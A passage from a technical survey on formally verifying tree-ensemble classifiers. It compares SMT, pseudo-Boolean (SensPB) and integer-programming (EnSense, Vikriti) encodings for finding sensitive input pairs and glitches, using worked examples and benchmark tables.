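Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues used this approach in *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* to check fairness, by searching for two inputs that differ only in protected features but get different classes. Their examples are mostly single trees and rule sets, so they don't need to handle sums over many trees. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) had already translated boosted ensembles into formulas, but to check whether small changes to an input can change the prediction.

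### The direct form

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a formula that combines logic and arithmetic has a solution. Given x + y > 10 and x < 3, for example, it could return x = 2 and y = 9. If the formula also required y < 7, the solver would report that there is no solution.

Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, turns each guard into an if-then-else term, which contains a test, the value if the test is true and the value if it is false. A branch that leads to another guard contains another such term. The two trees of the television model become

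T1 = If(f1 < 10, If(f2 < 5, 0.1, 1.1), If(f3 < 10, 1.2, 1.1))

T2 = If(f2 < 3, If(f3 < 15, −1.2, 0.6), If(f1 < 7, 10, −10))

A question about sensitivity needs two copies of the model, one for each input. For sensitivity to f3 at p = 0.15, where one raw output must be at least 0.62 and the other at most −0.62, the conditions are

f1 = f1′ and f2 = f2′

T1 + T2 ≥ 0.62

T1′ + T2′ ≤ −0.62

The inputs (6, 2, 17) and (6, 2, 14) satisfy them, with raw outputs of 0.7 and −1.1.

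At p = 0.2, the limits are 0.85 and −0.85, and there is no solution, so the model is insensitive to f3 at this gap. If f2 is 3 or more, the second tree gives 10 or −10 whatever f3 is, and the first tree's output is too small to change the class. If f2 is below 3, the result depends on f1. When f1 is below 10, the highest possible output is 0.7, which is below the upper limit. When f1 is 10 or more, the lowest possible output is −0.1, which is above the lower limit.

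Kumar warns of two mistakes in translating real models. The first is leaving out the base score, a constant that XGBoost adds to the sum of the trees but stores separately. Without it, every output of the formula is off by the same amount. The second is ignoring rounding, which VoTE also has to match. SMT solvers use exact arithmetic, so Kumar rounds the thresholds and features to 32 bits and checks every solution by running it through the original model.

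Solvers can take much longer to answer questions about two inputs than questions about one. Kumar's models use four features to predict whether an earthquake will make the ground spread sideways. For a model with 100 trees of depth 5, questions about a single input typically took less than 5 seconds. Proving that stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk took 480 seconds, because the formula needs two inputs that differ only in the strength of the shaking.

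Checking each tree separately proved the same thing in 0.6 seconds, since the sum of the trees' outputs cannot decrease if no tree's output decreases. This shortcut doesn't work for sensitivity, because a tree that tests a chosen feature will usually change its output when that feature changes, and whether the class flips depends on the sum of all the outputs.

### Replacing numbers with bits

A tree ensemble's output depends only on the cell an input falls in, not on the exact feature values. Ahmad and colleagues' tool, SensPB, therefore describes each input with bits. It uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over bits and can also express logical rules. For example, "if a, then b" becomes b ≥ a, and "if a and b, then c" becomes c ≥ a + b − 1.

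For each threshold, SensPB creates a bit that is 1 if the feature is below the threshold. The television model has six bits: a7 and a10 for f1, b3 and b5 for f2, and c10 and c15 for f3. For example, an input with f1 = 8 has a7 = 0 and a10 = 1.

Ordering constraints exclude impossible combinations, such as a value below 7 but not below 10:

a7 ≤ a10, b3 ≤ b5, c10 ≤ c15

These constraints leave exactly one combination of bits for each interval of a feature. *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) uses similar bits and relates them to the "order encoding", an established way to express whole numbers in logic.

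The second input has its own six bits. For every feature outside F, the bits of the two inputs must match. If F contains only f3, then a7, a10, b3 and b5 must be the same for both inputs.

SensPB also creates a bit for each node of each tree. The bit is 1 if the input visits that node. In the second tree, let D be the root, E the node that tests f3 < 15 and H the node that tests f1 < 7. Let L1 to L4 be the leaves with values −1.2, 0.6, 10 and −10.

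| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D = 1 | Every input visits the root |
| E ≥ D + b3 − 1 | If f2 < 3, the input goes from D to E |
| H ≥ D − b3 | If f2 ≥ 3, it goes from D to H |
| L1 ≥ E + c15 − 1 | If f3 < 15, it goes from E to L1 |
| L2 ≥ E − c15 | If f3 ≥ 15, it goes from E to L2 |
| L3 ≥ H + a7 − 1 | If f1 < 7, it goes from H to L3 |
| L4 ≥ H − a7 | If f1 ≥ 7, it goes from H to L4 |
| L1 + L2 + L3 + L4 = 1 | The input reaches exactly one leaf |

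For the input (6, 2, 17), b3 is 1 and c15 is 0, so the constraints force E and L2 to be 1.

The guarantee given by Ahmad and colleagues depends on the last constraint, although they describe it as an optional aid to the solver. The other constraints force the correct leaf's bit to be 1 but don't force the other leaf bits to be 0. Without the last constraint, a solver could also set L3 to 1 for an input that doesn't reach that leaf, which would add 10 to the output.

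The final step is to add up the leaf values. Pseudo-Boolean solvers need whole numbers, so SensPB multiplies each leaf value by a precision factor α and rounds the result. Let M1 to M4 be the leaves of the first tree, with values 0.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.1. With α = 20 and p = 0.15, the condition on the first input is

2·M1 + 22·M2 + 24·M3 + 22·M4 − 24·L1 + 12·L2 + 200·L3 − 200·L4 ≥ 12

The limit is 12, which is 20 × 0.62 = 12.4 rounded down. For the second input, the same sum over its own bits must be at most −12. The pair found earlier meets both constraints. The input (6, 2, 17) reaches M1 and L2, which gives 14, and (6, 2, 14) reaches M1 and L1, which gives −22.

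The television model needs 20 bits per input, six for thresholds and 14 for nodes. A model with 100 full trees of depth 6 has at most 6,300 thresholds and 12,700 nodes, so the two inputs together need at most 38,000 bits. The formula's size grows in proportion to the model's size, but solving it can take exponential time.

### What a result guarantees

SensPB always rounds in the direction that makes the constraints easier to satisfy. For the input that needs a high output, it rounds the leaf values up and the limit down, and it does the reverse for the other input. Every real sensitive pair therefore satisfies the rounded constraints, so if these constraints have no solution, the model is insensitive at the chosen gap. It may still be sensitive at a smaller gap, as the television model is to f3.

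A reported pair, on the other hand, may fall slightly short of the gap. Each rounding changes a number by less than 1. With m trees, the condition on each input involves m leaf values and one limit, so the total error is less than m + 1. Dividing by α converts this to raw output:

c(x) ≥ δ − (m + 1)/α and c(x′) ≤ −δ + (m + 1)/α

With 100 trees and α = 1,000, the shortfall is at most about 0.1. If the target is 0.62, one raw output is at least 0.52 and the other is at most −0.52, so the two inputs still get different classes. These bounds correspond to probabilities of about 0.63 and 0.37 instead of 0.65 and 0.35.

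The television model shows how a low α can produce a false result. At p = 0.2, the model is insensitive to f3. With α = 5, SensPB would round M1's scaled value up from 0.5 to 1, and L2's would be exactly 3. It would also round the limit down from 4.2 to 4, so the two values' sum of 4 would meet it. SensPB would then report a pair whose higher output is 0.7, although the gap requires 0.85. With α = 20, the sum is 14 and the limit is 16, so the solver correctly finds no solution.

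Ahmad and colleagues prove that a high enough α removes all such false results for a given model and gap. A model has only finitely many outputs, so the highest output below δ is some distance from it. Once the rounding error is smaller than this distance, no output below δ can pass, and the same reasoning applies at −δ. The distance is usually unknown, but a user can run a reported pair through the model and repeat the search with a higher α if the pair does not meet the required gap.

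### How fast it is

Ahmad and colleagues tested SensPB on boosted-tree models, most of them from earlier work by Chen and colleagues and some that they trained themselves on random data. They checked one feature at a time with p = 0.15 and a limit of one hour per feature. They set α to ten times the number of trees, which keeps the possible shortfall at about 0.1. They compared SensPB with their own implementation of the direct SMT approach and with Veritas, which tries the most promising combinations of leaves first.

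| Model | Trees | Depth | SensPB, average (s) | SensPB, slowest feature (s) | SMT, average (s) | Veritas (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, robust | 4 | 5 | 2.76 | 2.81 | 2.76 | 2.5 |
| Breast cancer, ordinary | 4 | 6 | 2.8 | 2.82 | 2.8 | 2.53 |
| Diabetes, robust | 20 | 5 | 3.02 | 3.2 | 3.44 | 3.2 |
| Diabetes, ordinary | 20 | 5 | 5.8 | 23 | 57.2 | 198.1 |
| Cod-RNA, ordinary | 80 | 4 | 8.3 | 12.9 | 106 | 346.2 |
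| Binary MNIST, robust | 50 | 6 | 14.9 | 15.3 | Time-out | Time-out |
| ijcnn1, robust | 60 | 8 | 330.7 | Time-out | Time-out | Out of memory |
| Higgs, ordinary | 100 | 8 | 1,188 | Time-out | Time-out | Time-out |
| Random data | 100 | 6 | 5.57 | 5.85 | Time-out | Not tested |
| Random data | 200 | 6 | 16.5 | 124.5 | Time-out | Not tested |

On the three smallest models, SensPB and the SMT version took about the same time. SensPB was 10 times as fast on the ordinary diabetes model and 13 times as fast on Cod-RNA. The SMT version timed out on all the larger models.

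SensPB's clearest success is on the MNIST model, which classifies images of digits. It proved the model insensitive to each of the ten pixels tested, in about 15 seconds per pixel. This may have been easier than expected for a model with 784 features, because each pixel probably appears in only a few guards.

The ijcnn1 and Higgs results are less clear. SensPB ran out of time on at least one feature of each model, and Ahmad and colleagues don't explain how they included time-outs in the averages. They also report that every feature they checked in these models was sensitive, but a search that times out cannot show this. They may have run those searches for longer in a separate test.

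The number of trees alone does not predict the running time. The 200-tree model trained on random data was much faster to check than the 60-tree ijcnn1 model. One reason may be that the ijcnn1 model has deeper trees, since a tree of depth 8 can have four times as many leaves as one of depth 6.

Ahmad and colleagues also varied p and α on the ijcnn1 model. The time stayed between 16 and 17 seconds as p increased from 0.1 to 0.2, but was 1,100 seconds at p = 0.4. A larger gap leaves fewer pairs to find, so the solver may have to search longer. The times for small p match the time for the fastest feature in the main experiment, so they may not be typical.

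Higher precision, by contrast, added almost no time in this test, although Ahmad and colleagues present α as a way to trade precision for speed. With α between 100 and 1,000,000, the search took between 16 and 22 seconds, with no clear trend. For 60 trees, the possible shortfall is 0.61 at α = 100, almost the entire target of 0.62, and 0.00006 at α = 1,000,000.

### Why the encoding matters more than the solver

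SensPB and the SMT version both used the Z3 solver. Ahmad and colleagues also tried a solver designed for pseudo-Boolean constraints, and it performed about as well as Z3. The speed-up therefore seems to come mainly from how they wrote the formula.

The direct form needs real-number arithmetic both to compare features with thresholds and to add up leaf values. An SMT solver typically makes logical choices and uses a separate arithmetic procedure to check whether they are consistent. If it chooses "f1 < 7" for one guard and "f1 ≥ 10" for another, the arithmetic procedure has to detect the conflict. In SensPB's form, the ordering constraint a7 ≤ a10 rules this out directly. The only arithmetic left is a sum of whole numbers for each input, which Ahmad and colleagues compare to the knapsack problem. They suggest that the SMT form obscures this structure.

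It is not clear which of these changes matters most, because Ahmad and colleagues did not test them separately. Their slides about the work write the SMT version's output condition with the same leaf bits as SensPB, but with the original leaf values instead of rounded whole numbers. If their SMT program also worked this way, the switch to whole numbers may explain much of the speed-up. Z3 may also use different internal methods for pseudo-Boolean constraints, in which case changing the formula also changed how the solver worked.

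Izza and colleagues report a similar result on the related task of finding small sets of features that are enough to guarantee a prediction, where formulas made only of yes/no variables often outperform SMT. These formulas are especially simple for forests in which each tree casts one vote, because the solver only counts votes and no leaf values need rounding. Izza and colleagues also give formulas for checking the fairness of voting forests.

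SensPB is no longer the fastest tool. In later tests on 1,290 problems, it timed out on 205, while an integer program by Varshney and colleagues solved them all.

### The comparison with Veritas

The running times for Veritas should be read with caution because it was built to maximise a quantity, not to decide whether a model is sensitive. Ahmad and colleagues used it to search for two inputs that differ in one feature and have outputs as far apart as possible. SensPB can stop at the first pair whose outputs differ by the required gap, while Veritas continues until it has proved that no other pair has outputs further apart. The two inputs Veritas finds may also receive the same class.

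For a fairer comparison, Ahmad and colleagues also ran Veritas for only as long as SensPB had needed. They counted its result as at least as good as SensPB's if the two outputs were more than 2p apart, even if both were in the same class. Even by this lenient standard, Veritas matched SensPB on none of the eight features of the Cod-RNA model, and on only three when it had an hour. On the ordinary diabetes model, it matched SensPB on five of the nine features, and on eight with an hour. It found no pair for the MNIST and Higgs models within an hour, and ran out of memory on ijcnn1 after about 15 minutes.

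The scores for the smallest models are weak evidence of how well a tool finds sensitive pairs. On the robust breast cancer model, Veritas did at least as well as SensPB for nine of the 11 features. But SensPB found only two of the 11 to be sensitive, so at least seven of those nine have no sensitive pair to find.

### Excluding impossible inputs

The formulas so far allow impossible combinations of feature values, but users can add constraints to exclude them. Kumar limits each feature to a range that covers 7,289 of the 7,291 sites in the earthquake data. Izza and colleagues require exactly one "yes" when a category is split into several yes/no columns.

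Rules that link two numerical features are easier to add in the direct SMT form, which keeps the features as numbers. For the breast cancer data, an SMT formula can require the worst area to be at least the mean area. A formula made of threshold bits needs a set of rules instead, such as "if the worst area is below 650, then the mean area is below 700".

Such constraints exclude impossible inputs but not unlikely ones. To favour realistic pairs, a solver has to maximise a measure of how likely an input is. Varshney and colleagues consider SensPB's approach difficult to extend in this way, and returned to integer programming.

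## Finding sensitive pairs near real data with integer programming

A solver that accepts any sensitive pair often returns two inputs that don't resemble the data. Varshney and colleagues give an example in which a handwritten-digit classifier labels one image a 3 and the other an 8, though both are shapeless blobs. In a more informative pair from the same work, both images look like a 3, but changing 20 of the 784 pixels makes the model label the second one an 8 with high confidence.

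Searches on tables of personal data also return unrealistic pairs. In a model for the Adult dataset, a search for two people who differ only in age returned a 66-year-old and an 86-year-old, both listed as never having worked but also as working 92 hours a week in transport. In a diabetes model, a search on blood pressure returned a pair of 81-year-olds, each with 17 pregnancies and a body mass index of 67.1. Both pairs prove that the models are sensitive, but they reveal little about how the models treat real people.

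To favour realistic pairs, a solver has to maximise some measure of realism, which mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers can do. Varshney and colleagues therefore started from the integer program that Kantchelian and colleagues had used to find the smallest change that alters a given input's predicted class. Applied directly to sensitivity, the program was slower than the pseudo-Boolean tool SensPB, so Varshney and colleagues first had to speed it up.

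### The basic integer program

The integer program describes an input with the same threshold variables and ordering constraints as SensPB, and it also has a variable for each leaf. Unlike SensPB, it has no variables for the nodes in between, and its constraints tie the leaves directly to the guards.

For the second tree of the television model, with leaves L1 to L4, the constraints are:

| Constraint | Meaning |
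|---|---|
| L1 + L2 + L3 + L4 = 1 | The input reaches exactly one leaf |
| L1 + L2 = b3 | It reaches L1 or L2 exactly when f2 < 3 |
| L1 ≤ c15 | It can reach L1 only if f3 < 15 |
| L2 ≤ 1 − c15 | It can reach L2 only if f3 ≥ 15 |
| L3 ≤ a7 | It can reach L3 only if f1 < 7 |
| L4 ≤ 1 − a7 | It can reach L4 only if f1 ≥ 7 |

The root's constraint is an equation because every input passes through the root, but the other guards have inequalities because an input might not reach them. In deeper trees, each constraint contains the sum of all the leaves on one side of the guard.

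For the input (6, 2, 17), b3 is 1 and c15 is 0. L1 and L2 must then add up to 1, and L1 must be 0, so L2 is 1. Once the threshold variables are whole numbers, the leaf variables must be too. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore let the leaf variables take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the program faster to solve.

A MILP solver typically starts with a relaxed version of the problem, in which the integer variables may also take fractional values. This version is quick to solve. If the solution gives an integer variable a fractional value, such as a7 = 0.5, the solver creates two branches, one with a7 = 0 and one with a7 = 1, and repeats the process in each. If the relaxed version of a branch has no solution, the branch has no integer solution either, so the solver can drop it. Leaving the leaf variables continuous gives the solver fewer variables to branch on.

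The television model needs 14 variables per input, and only the six threshold variables must be whole numbers. The leaf values can keep their decimals, so there is no precision factor to choose. But MILP solvers allow tiny violations of the constraints, so it is still sensible to check a reported pair by running it through the model.

As with SensPB, a search for sensitive pairs needs two copies of the variables, and the threshold variables must match for every feature outside the chosen set F. A prime marks the second copy, as in a7′. The gap supplies the last two constraints:

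0.1·M1 + 1.1·M2 + 1.2·M3 + 1.1·M4 − 1.2·L1 + 0.6·L2 + 10·L3 − 10·L4 ≥ δ

0.1·M1′ + 1.1·M2′ + 1.2·M3′ + 1.1·M4′ − 1.2·L1′ + 0.6·L2′ + 10·L3′ − 10·L4′ ≤ −δ

M1 to M4 are the leaves of the first tree.

### Three additions that speed up the search

**Matching leaves.** Varshney and colleagues call a leaf unaffected if no guard on the path to it tests a feature in F. If F contains only f3, the unaffected leaves of the television model are M1, M2, L3 and L4. An input that reaches such a leaf still reaches it after f3 changes, so the integer program can require M1 = M1′, M2 = M2′, L3 = L3′ and L4 = L4′. In practice, many leaves are unaffected when F contains a single feature.

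These equations exclude no real pair. Suppose one input reaches an unaffected leaf and the other reaches a different leaf of the same tree. Their paths must separate at some guard. That guard is on the path to the unaffected leaf, so it tests a feature outside F. Both inputs have the same value for that feature, so they would take the same branch, which is a contradiction.

**A shorter gap constraint.** Subtracting the second output constraint from the first shows that the two outputs must differ by at least 2δ. The unaffected leaves cancel out, which leaves

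1.2·(M3 − M3′) + 1.1·(M4 − M4′) − 1.2·(L1 − L1′) + 0.6·(L2 − L2′) ≥ 2δ

Every sensitive pair satisfies this constraint, because it follows from the others, but some pairs that satisfy it are not sensitive. For example, at p = 0.2, 2δ is about 1.69, and moving f3 from 14 to 17 at (6, 2, 14) changes the output by 1.8, but the higher output is only 0.7, below the required 0.85. The program therefore still needs the original output constraints.

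Finding a sensitive pair does not require maximising anything, but MILP solvers are designed to optimise an objective. Varshney and colleagues therefore maximise the difference between the two outputs. This directs the search towards pairs with the required output gap, without changing which pairs are valid.

Constraints that exclude no pairs can still help the solver. Varshney and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the shorter sum, but the new constraints also exclude fractional solutions. In the television model at p = 0.25, for example, δ is about 1.1 and there is no sensitive pair for f3. In the relaxed version of the basic program, however, b3 and a7 can both be 0.5. One copy can then give half its weight to L3, whose value is 10, while the other copy gives half to L4, whose value is −10. The total outputs can be 5.9 and −5.0, well beyond the gap, so the solver has to branch to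 rule out a real pair.

The matching constraints rule this out by requiring L3 = L3′ and L4 = L4′. The shorter gap constraint is also enough, because its left side can't exceed 1.9 even with fractions, while 2δ is about 2.2. The relaxed version therefore has no solution, and the solver can stop without branching.

Varshney and colleagues also ran their program without these constraints. With them, it ran up to ten times as fast and timed out far less often. Adding the matching constraints to the shorter gap constraint made little further difference, which fits the television example. They varied only these two kinds of constraint, so the test does not show how much the objective contributes.

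### More than two classes

A multiclass sensitive pair for two chosen classes a and b consists of an input x on which the raw output for a exceeds that for every other class by at least η, and an input x′ on which the raw output for b does.

Only the gap constraints and the objective have to change. The shorter gap constraint comes from comparing a and b with each other. For x, the lead of a over b must be at least η, and for x′, the lead of b over a must be at least η. Adding the two conditions and rearranging gives

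(s_a(x) − s_a(x′)) + (s_b(x′) − s_b(x)) ≥ 2η

The unaffected leaves again cancel out. This constraint also omits the trees of all the other classes, so in a ten-class model with equally many trees per class, it involves only a fifth of the trees. The full conditions still cover every class, because otherwise a third class might win.

A result for one pair of classes doesn't carry over to the others. A ten-class model has 45 pairs, so proving it insensitive to a feature takes 45 searches. Varshney and colleagues checked 100 pixels in each of four image models. Those checks account for at least 400 of their 538 multiclass problems, so they can't have tested much more than one pair of classes per pixel on average.

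### Favouring common feature values

Varshney and colleagues use two methods to keep the pairs close to the data. One scores each input by how common its feature values are. The thresholds divide each feature's range into intervals, and the share of training rows in an interval serves as the probability of a value there. An input's score is the product of the shares for all its feature values, and a pair's score is the product of its two inputs' scores. The solver then looks for the sensitive pair with the highest score.

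A MILP solver can maximise a sum but not a product, so the program uses logarithms. Suppose a model has income thresholds at 30,000 and 60,000, and the three intervals contain 50%, 40% and 10% of the training rows. Let q30 be 1 if income is below 30,000, and q60 be 1 if it is below 60,000. The logarithm of the share is then

−2.30 + 1.39·q60 + 0.22·q30

For an income above 60,000, both variables are 0 and the result is −2.30, the natural logarithm of 0.1. For an income between the thresholds, q60 adds 1.39, which gives log 0.4. Below 30,000, q30 adds another 0.22, which gives log 0.5. Kantchelian and colleagues had already used weighted threshold variables to measure the distance between two inputs.

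An interval with no training rows has a share of zero, which has no logarithm. The published formula does not cover this case, so a program has to replace the zero with a small number or exclude the interval.

This objective replaces the one that maximises the output difference, because a linear program has only one objective. The search also becomes harder, since the solver has to prove that no other sensitive pair has a higher score, whereas the plain search can stop at the first pair it finds.

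The method multiplies the shares as if the features were independent, so it can fail when they are strongly correlated. For example, a dataset of workers might have two features, age and years of experience, where everyone under 30 has less than ten years of experience and everyone else has at least ten.

| Age | Experience | Actual share of rows | Product of separate shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | Under 10 years | 40% | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
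| Under 30 | 10 years or more | 0% | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| 30 to 49 | Under 10 years | 0% | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| 30 to 49 | 10 years or more | 30% | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| 50 or over | Under 10 years | 0% | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| 50 or over | 10 years or more | 30% | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |

Workers under 30 with at least ten years of experience get the highest score because that age group and that level of experience are each the most common, but no worker in the data has both. Suppose a model also uses sex, and changing it flips the decision in all six groups. A search for pairs that differ only in sex would then return a pair from this empty group.

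### Excluding regions without data

The other method deals with such combinations directly. It looks for cavities, which are boxes in the input space that contain no training rows, and forbids the solver to place an input there. In the example, the box with age under 30 and experience of at least ten years is a cavity. Its opposite is a clause:

age ≥ 30 or experience < 10

Let y be 1 if age is below 30, and e be 1 if experience is below 10. The clause then becomes the linear constraint e ≥ y. Under this constraint, the highest remaining score is 0.18, which belongs to groups that contain real workers.

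An SMT solver finds the cavities, which are boxes that contain no training rows. It chooses which features limit a box and which thresholds serve as the lower and upper bounds. The formula requires every training row to fall outside the bounds on at least one of these features. The solver looks for a box that spans as many thresholds as possible, since a larger box excludes more. The program then forbids that answer and searches for the next box. It starts with boxes limited on a single feature and moves on to boxes limited on more.

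Varshney and colleagues used the SMT solver Z3 for this step. They allowed at most 1,500 clauses, each with at most three comparisons, and removed unnecessary comparisons from the clauses. These limits keep the description of the data coarse. Clauses this short can exclude some records whose mean area is above the worst area, as in the breast cancer glitch, but they can't exclude a combination that is impossible only because of how five features interact.

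Excluding every empty cell would rule out too many sensitive pairs, because a pair would count only if both of its inputs fell in occupied cells. In a large ensemble most cells are empty, including many in which future inputs will fall. Even a large cavity in a small dataset may be due to chance.

### How fast the search is

Varshney and colleagues call their tool EnSense in the conference version of their paper and SViM in the long version. Both versions report the same speed-ups, time-outs and distances. They tested the tool on 36 ensembles, 28 with two classes and eight with more. They count 18 datasets, but at most 12 are distinct, because some are listed twice, once for a robust model and once for an ordinary one.

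In their abstract, Varshney and colleagues say that the method scales to ensembles with up to 800 trees of depth 8, but none of the models they list has both that many trees and that depth. Those with 800 trees have a maximum depth of 5 or 6, and those with depth 8 have 60 trees. This matters because a tree of depth 8 can have four times as many leaves as one of depth 6.

For the two-class models, they checked every feature separately at three gaps, which gave 1,290 problems. The gaps were raw outputs of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, or p of about 0.12, 0.23 and 0.32. Each search ran on one processor core with a one-hour limit.

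| | Two classes | More than two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 1,290 | 538 |
| Time-outs, EnSense | 0 | 0 |
| Time-outs, basic integer program | 153 | 256 |
| Time-outs, SensPB | 205 | Not applicable |
| Average speed-up over the basic program | About 8 times | About 15 times |
| Average speed-up over SensPB | About 5 times | Not applicable |

The speed-ups leave out problems that took less than a second. By this measure the basic program was slower than SensPB, but it timed out less often, so neither was clearly better. The comparison with the basic program is better evidence for the three additions, because EnSense and SensPB also use different kinds of solver. EnSense uses Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver.

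The multiclass results show where the additions help. The times below are averages per problem that count each time-out as two hours, so they partly reflect this penalty.

| Model | EnSense (s) | Basic integer program (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Forest cover, robust | 139 | 3,086 |
| Forest cover, ordinary | 214 | 3,087 |
| Fashion-MNIST, robust | 119 | 5,668 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 68 | 5,002 |
| MNIST, robust | 109 | 3,344 |
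| MNIST, ordinary | 76 | 3,588 |
| Red wine | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Iris | 0.01 | 0.01 |

EnSense was far faster on the six larger models and no faster on the two small ones. Each pixel in an image model probably affects only a small part of the trees, so many leaves would be unaffected. For the Fashion-MNIST and MNIST models, the tests covered only the 100 pixels that the trees used most.

Varshney and colleagues also adapted Veritas, the tool that tries the most promising leaf combinations first, to multiclass sensitivity. In 20 minutes per problem, it matched EnSense on the red wine model, found a gap 2% as large as EnSense's on Iris, and found nothing on the other six. As in the earlier comparison by Ahmad and colleagues, Veritas was used for a task it was not designed for.

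Searches were faster when several features could vary than when only one could. Varshney and colleagues let one to five randomly chosen features vary, with 430 problems for each number of features. They attribute the difference to the two inputs having to match on fewer features. Another likely reason is that larger sets of varying features have more sensitive pairs, so the solver finds one sooner.

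Varshney and colleagues give no separate running times for searches that maximise the frequency score or for finding the cavities, so we cannot tell from these times how much longer it takes to find pairs near real data.

### How close the pairs are to the data

To compare the methods, Varshney and colleagues measured how far each pair was from the nearest training row. Every input that reaches the same leaves gets the same output, so they measured the distance to the whole box of such inputs rather than to the two reported inputs. If a training row lies inside the box, the distance is zero. The measure ignores the features in F.

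| Method | Average distance | Closer than the plain search | Further than the plain search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 0.57 | – | – |
| Cavities excluded | 0.31 | 81% | 16% |
| Frequency score | 0.26 | 77% | 22% |
| Both | 0.17 | 86% | 12% |

Excluding cavities improved on the plain search more often than the frequency score did, but the frequency score reduced the average distance to real data more. Combining the two worked best. When the combined method did better than the plain search, its pairs were closer to real data by 0.47 on average, and when it did worse, they were further away by only 0.06. Compared with the frequency score alone, the combined method found closer pairs in 56% of cases and more distant ones in 28%.

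The individual examples are more mixed than the averages, because a pair can be close to the data and still not describe a possible patient. For the diabetes model, the combined search found a 21-year-old whose prediction flips when blood pressure changes from 70 to 79. The distance to the data fell from 0.35 to 0.03. But both this person and the nearest training row have a skin thickness of 0 and an insulin level of 0, which probably stand for missing measurements.

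For the Adult model, the age pair's distance from the training data fell from 0.66 to 0.02. The new pair, the 33-year-old and the 46-year-old from the earlier example, combines "Female" with "Husband", which looks no more realistic than the old pair. But the nearest training row is a man. If the measure counts a difference in a yes/no feature as 1, the distance can be 0.02 only if the box also contains men. In that case, the odd record is one of many inputs in the box, and a more natural one would have shown the same flip. Users would learn more if the tool picked the point in the box closest to a real row.

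In the pair that differs only in sex, one person is a female "Husband". The pair's distance of 0.11 can't reflect this odd combination because it leaves out sex, the chosen feature. A low distance shows that the shared features are realistic, but not that they are realistic in combination with both values of the chosen feature.

### When no realistic pair turns up

The conclusion we can draw from a failed search depends on the constraints. If the solver shows that the program without cavities has no solution, the model has no sensitive pair at that gap anywhere in the input space. This still holds when the frequency score is the objective, because an objective doesn't exclude any pairs. A search that times out is inconclusive.

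If the program forbids cavities, the absence of a solution proves only that no sensitive pair exists outside them. Running the search again without the clauses that forbid cavities would show whether the model is sensitive inside them. Pairs inside cavities can matter because new customers may differ from the training data, and they could matter most in fraud detection, where someone who wants to manipulate the model can choose an unusual input on purpose.

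A user can also require a minimum frequency score. If no pair reaches it, every sensitive pair consists of inputs that are rare according to the product of the separate shares. Such inputs may still be common in reality, because the product ignores correlations. In the workers example, a minimum of 0.2 per input would exclude every group that contains workers and leave only the group that contains none.

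The search may also return a pair that is far from the data. Closer sensitive pairs may still exist, because neither method minimises the distance to the data. In 12% of cases, the plain search found a closer pair than the combined method did.

For a single feature, a program can also check every training row separately, as it can for glitches. With 100 thresholds and 30,000 rows, this takes about three million model evaluations and finds every sensitive pair whose shared features match a training row exactly. The integer program is needed for inputs that differ from all the rows, which include those of most future customers.

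Finding one realistic pair does not show how many others exist, which Naik and colleagues see as a shortcoming of both SensPB and the integer program.

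## Searching for glitches with integer programming

The integer program for sensitive pairs has two copies of a model's variables, one for each input. A search for glitches needs a third copy, because a glitch consists of three inputs. Chandra and colleagues, who defined glitches, wrote a tool called Vikriti that works this way. It takes a tree ensemble and can perform three tasks:

- Given a feature and a number α, it looks for a glitch in that feature with a magnitude above α, or proves that there is none.
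- Given only α, it does the same for all features at once.
- Given only the model, it looks for the glitch with the largest magnitude.

### Linking three copies

Each of the three copies has the threshold variables, leaf variables and tree constraints that Kantchelian and colleagues devised for a single input. When the search varies only one feature, the copies must agree on all the others, and that feature must increase from the first input to the third.

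The television model has a small glitch in f3. If f1 is 12 and f2 is 2, its outputs are:

| Input | f3 | c10 (f3 < 10) | c15 (f3 < 15) | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Raw output | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | −1.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| High | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1 |

As f3 rises, a threshold variable can only change from 1 to 0, so the program can impose the order by requiring that c10 and c15 never increase from one input to the next.

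For a canyon like this one, the steepness condition becomes two constraints:

low output − middle output ≥ α × distance

high output − middle output ≥ α × distance

For a hill, the differences on the left change sign. Chandra and colleagues leave out the details of the encoding, but the threshold variables are enough to express the shortest distance. The low input can be as high as the end of its interval, which is 30 − 15·c15 − 5·c10, and the high input can be as low as the start of its interval, which is 15 − 5·c15 − 10·c10. In this example, these bounds are 10 and 15, so the distance is 5. The smaller jump is 0.1, so the magnitude is close to 0.02.

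To search all features at once, the program also has to choose which feature may differ between the copies. One way is to add a 0/1 variable for each feature, require exactly one of them to be 1, and let a feature's threshold variables differ only if its 0/1 variable is 1.

The definition uses strict inequalities, such as a low value below 10, but Gurobi, the MILP solver that Vikriti uses, accepts only "at most", "at least" and "equal to". With strict inequalities, a problem may have no best solution. In the television model, for instance, the magnitude gets closer to 0.02 as the low value approaches 10 but never reaches it. Kantchelian and colleagues handle this by adding a margin of 0.0001. For glitches, the margin could matter when thresholds are very close together. If two thresholds are 0.00005 apart, adding 0.0001 triples the distance and cuts the magnitude to a third.

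### Searching part of the input space

A user can limit the search by constraining the values of the three inputs. In the television model, setting a10 to 1 in all three copies restricts the search to inputs with f1 below 10. The search then finds no glitch that flips the decision, because the first tree doesn't test f3 on these inputs.

Chandra and colleagues used such limits to search around individual test inputs when they compared glitches with robustness violations. Each search took less than a second.

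As in searches for sensitive pairs, limits can also exclude impossible inputs, such as the negative standard error in the breast cancer example.

### Only glitches that flip the decision

Vikriti's requirement that the decision flip and flip back, mentioned earlier, is stricter than the definition.

In the television model, the steepest glitch under the definition is the canyon in f2 described earlier. Its smaller jump is 1 and the distance is about 2, so its magnitude is close to 0.5. That is 25 times the magnitude of the glitch in f3. Vikriti would not report the canyon, because the decision does not flip back.

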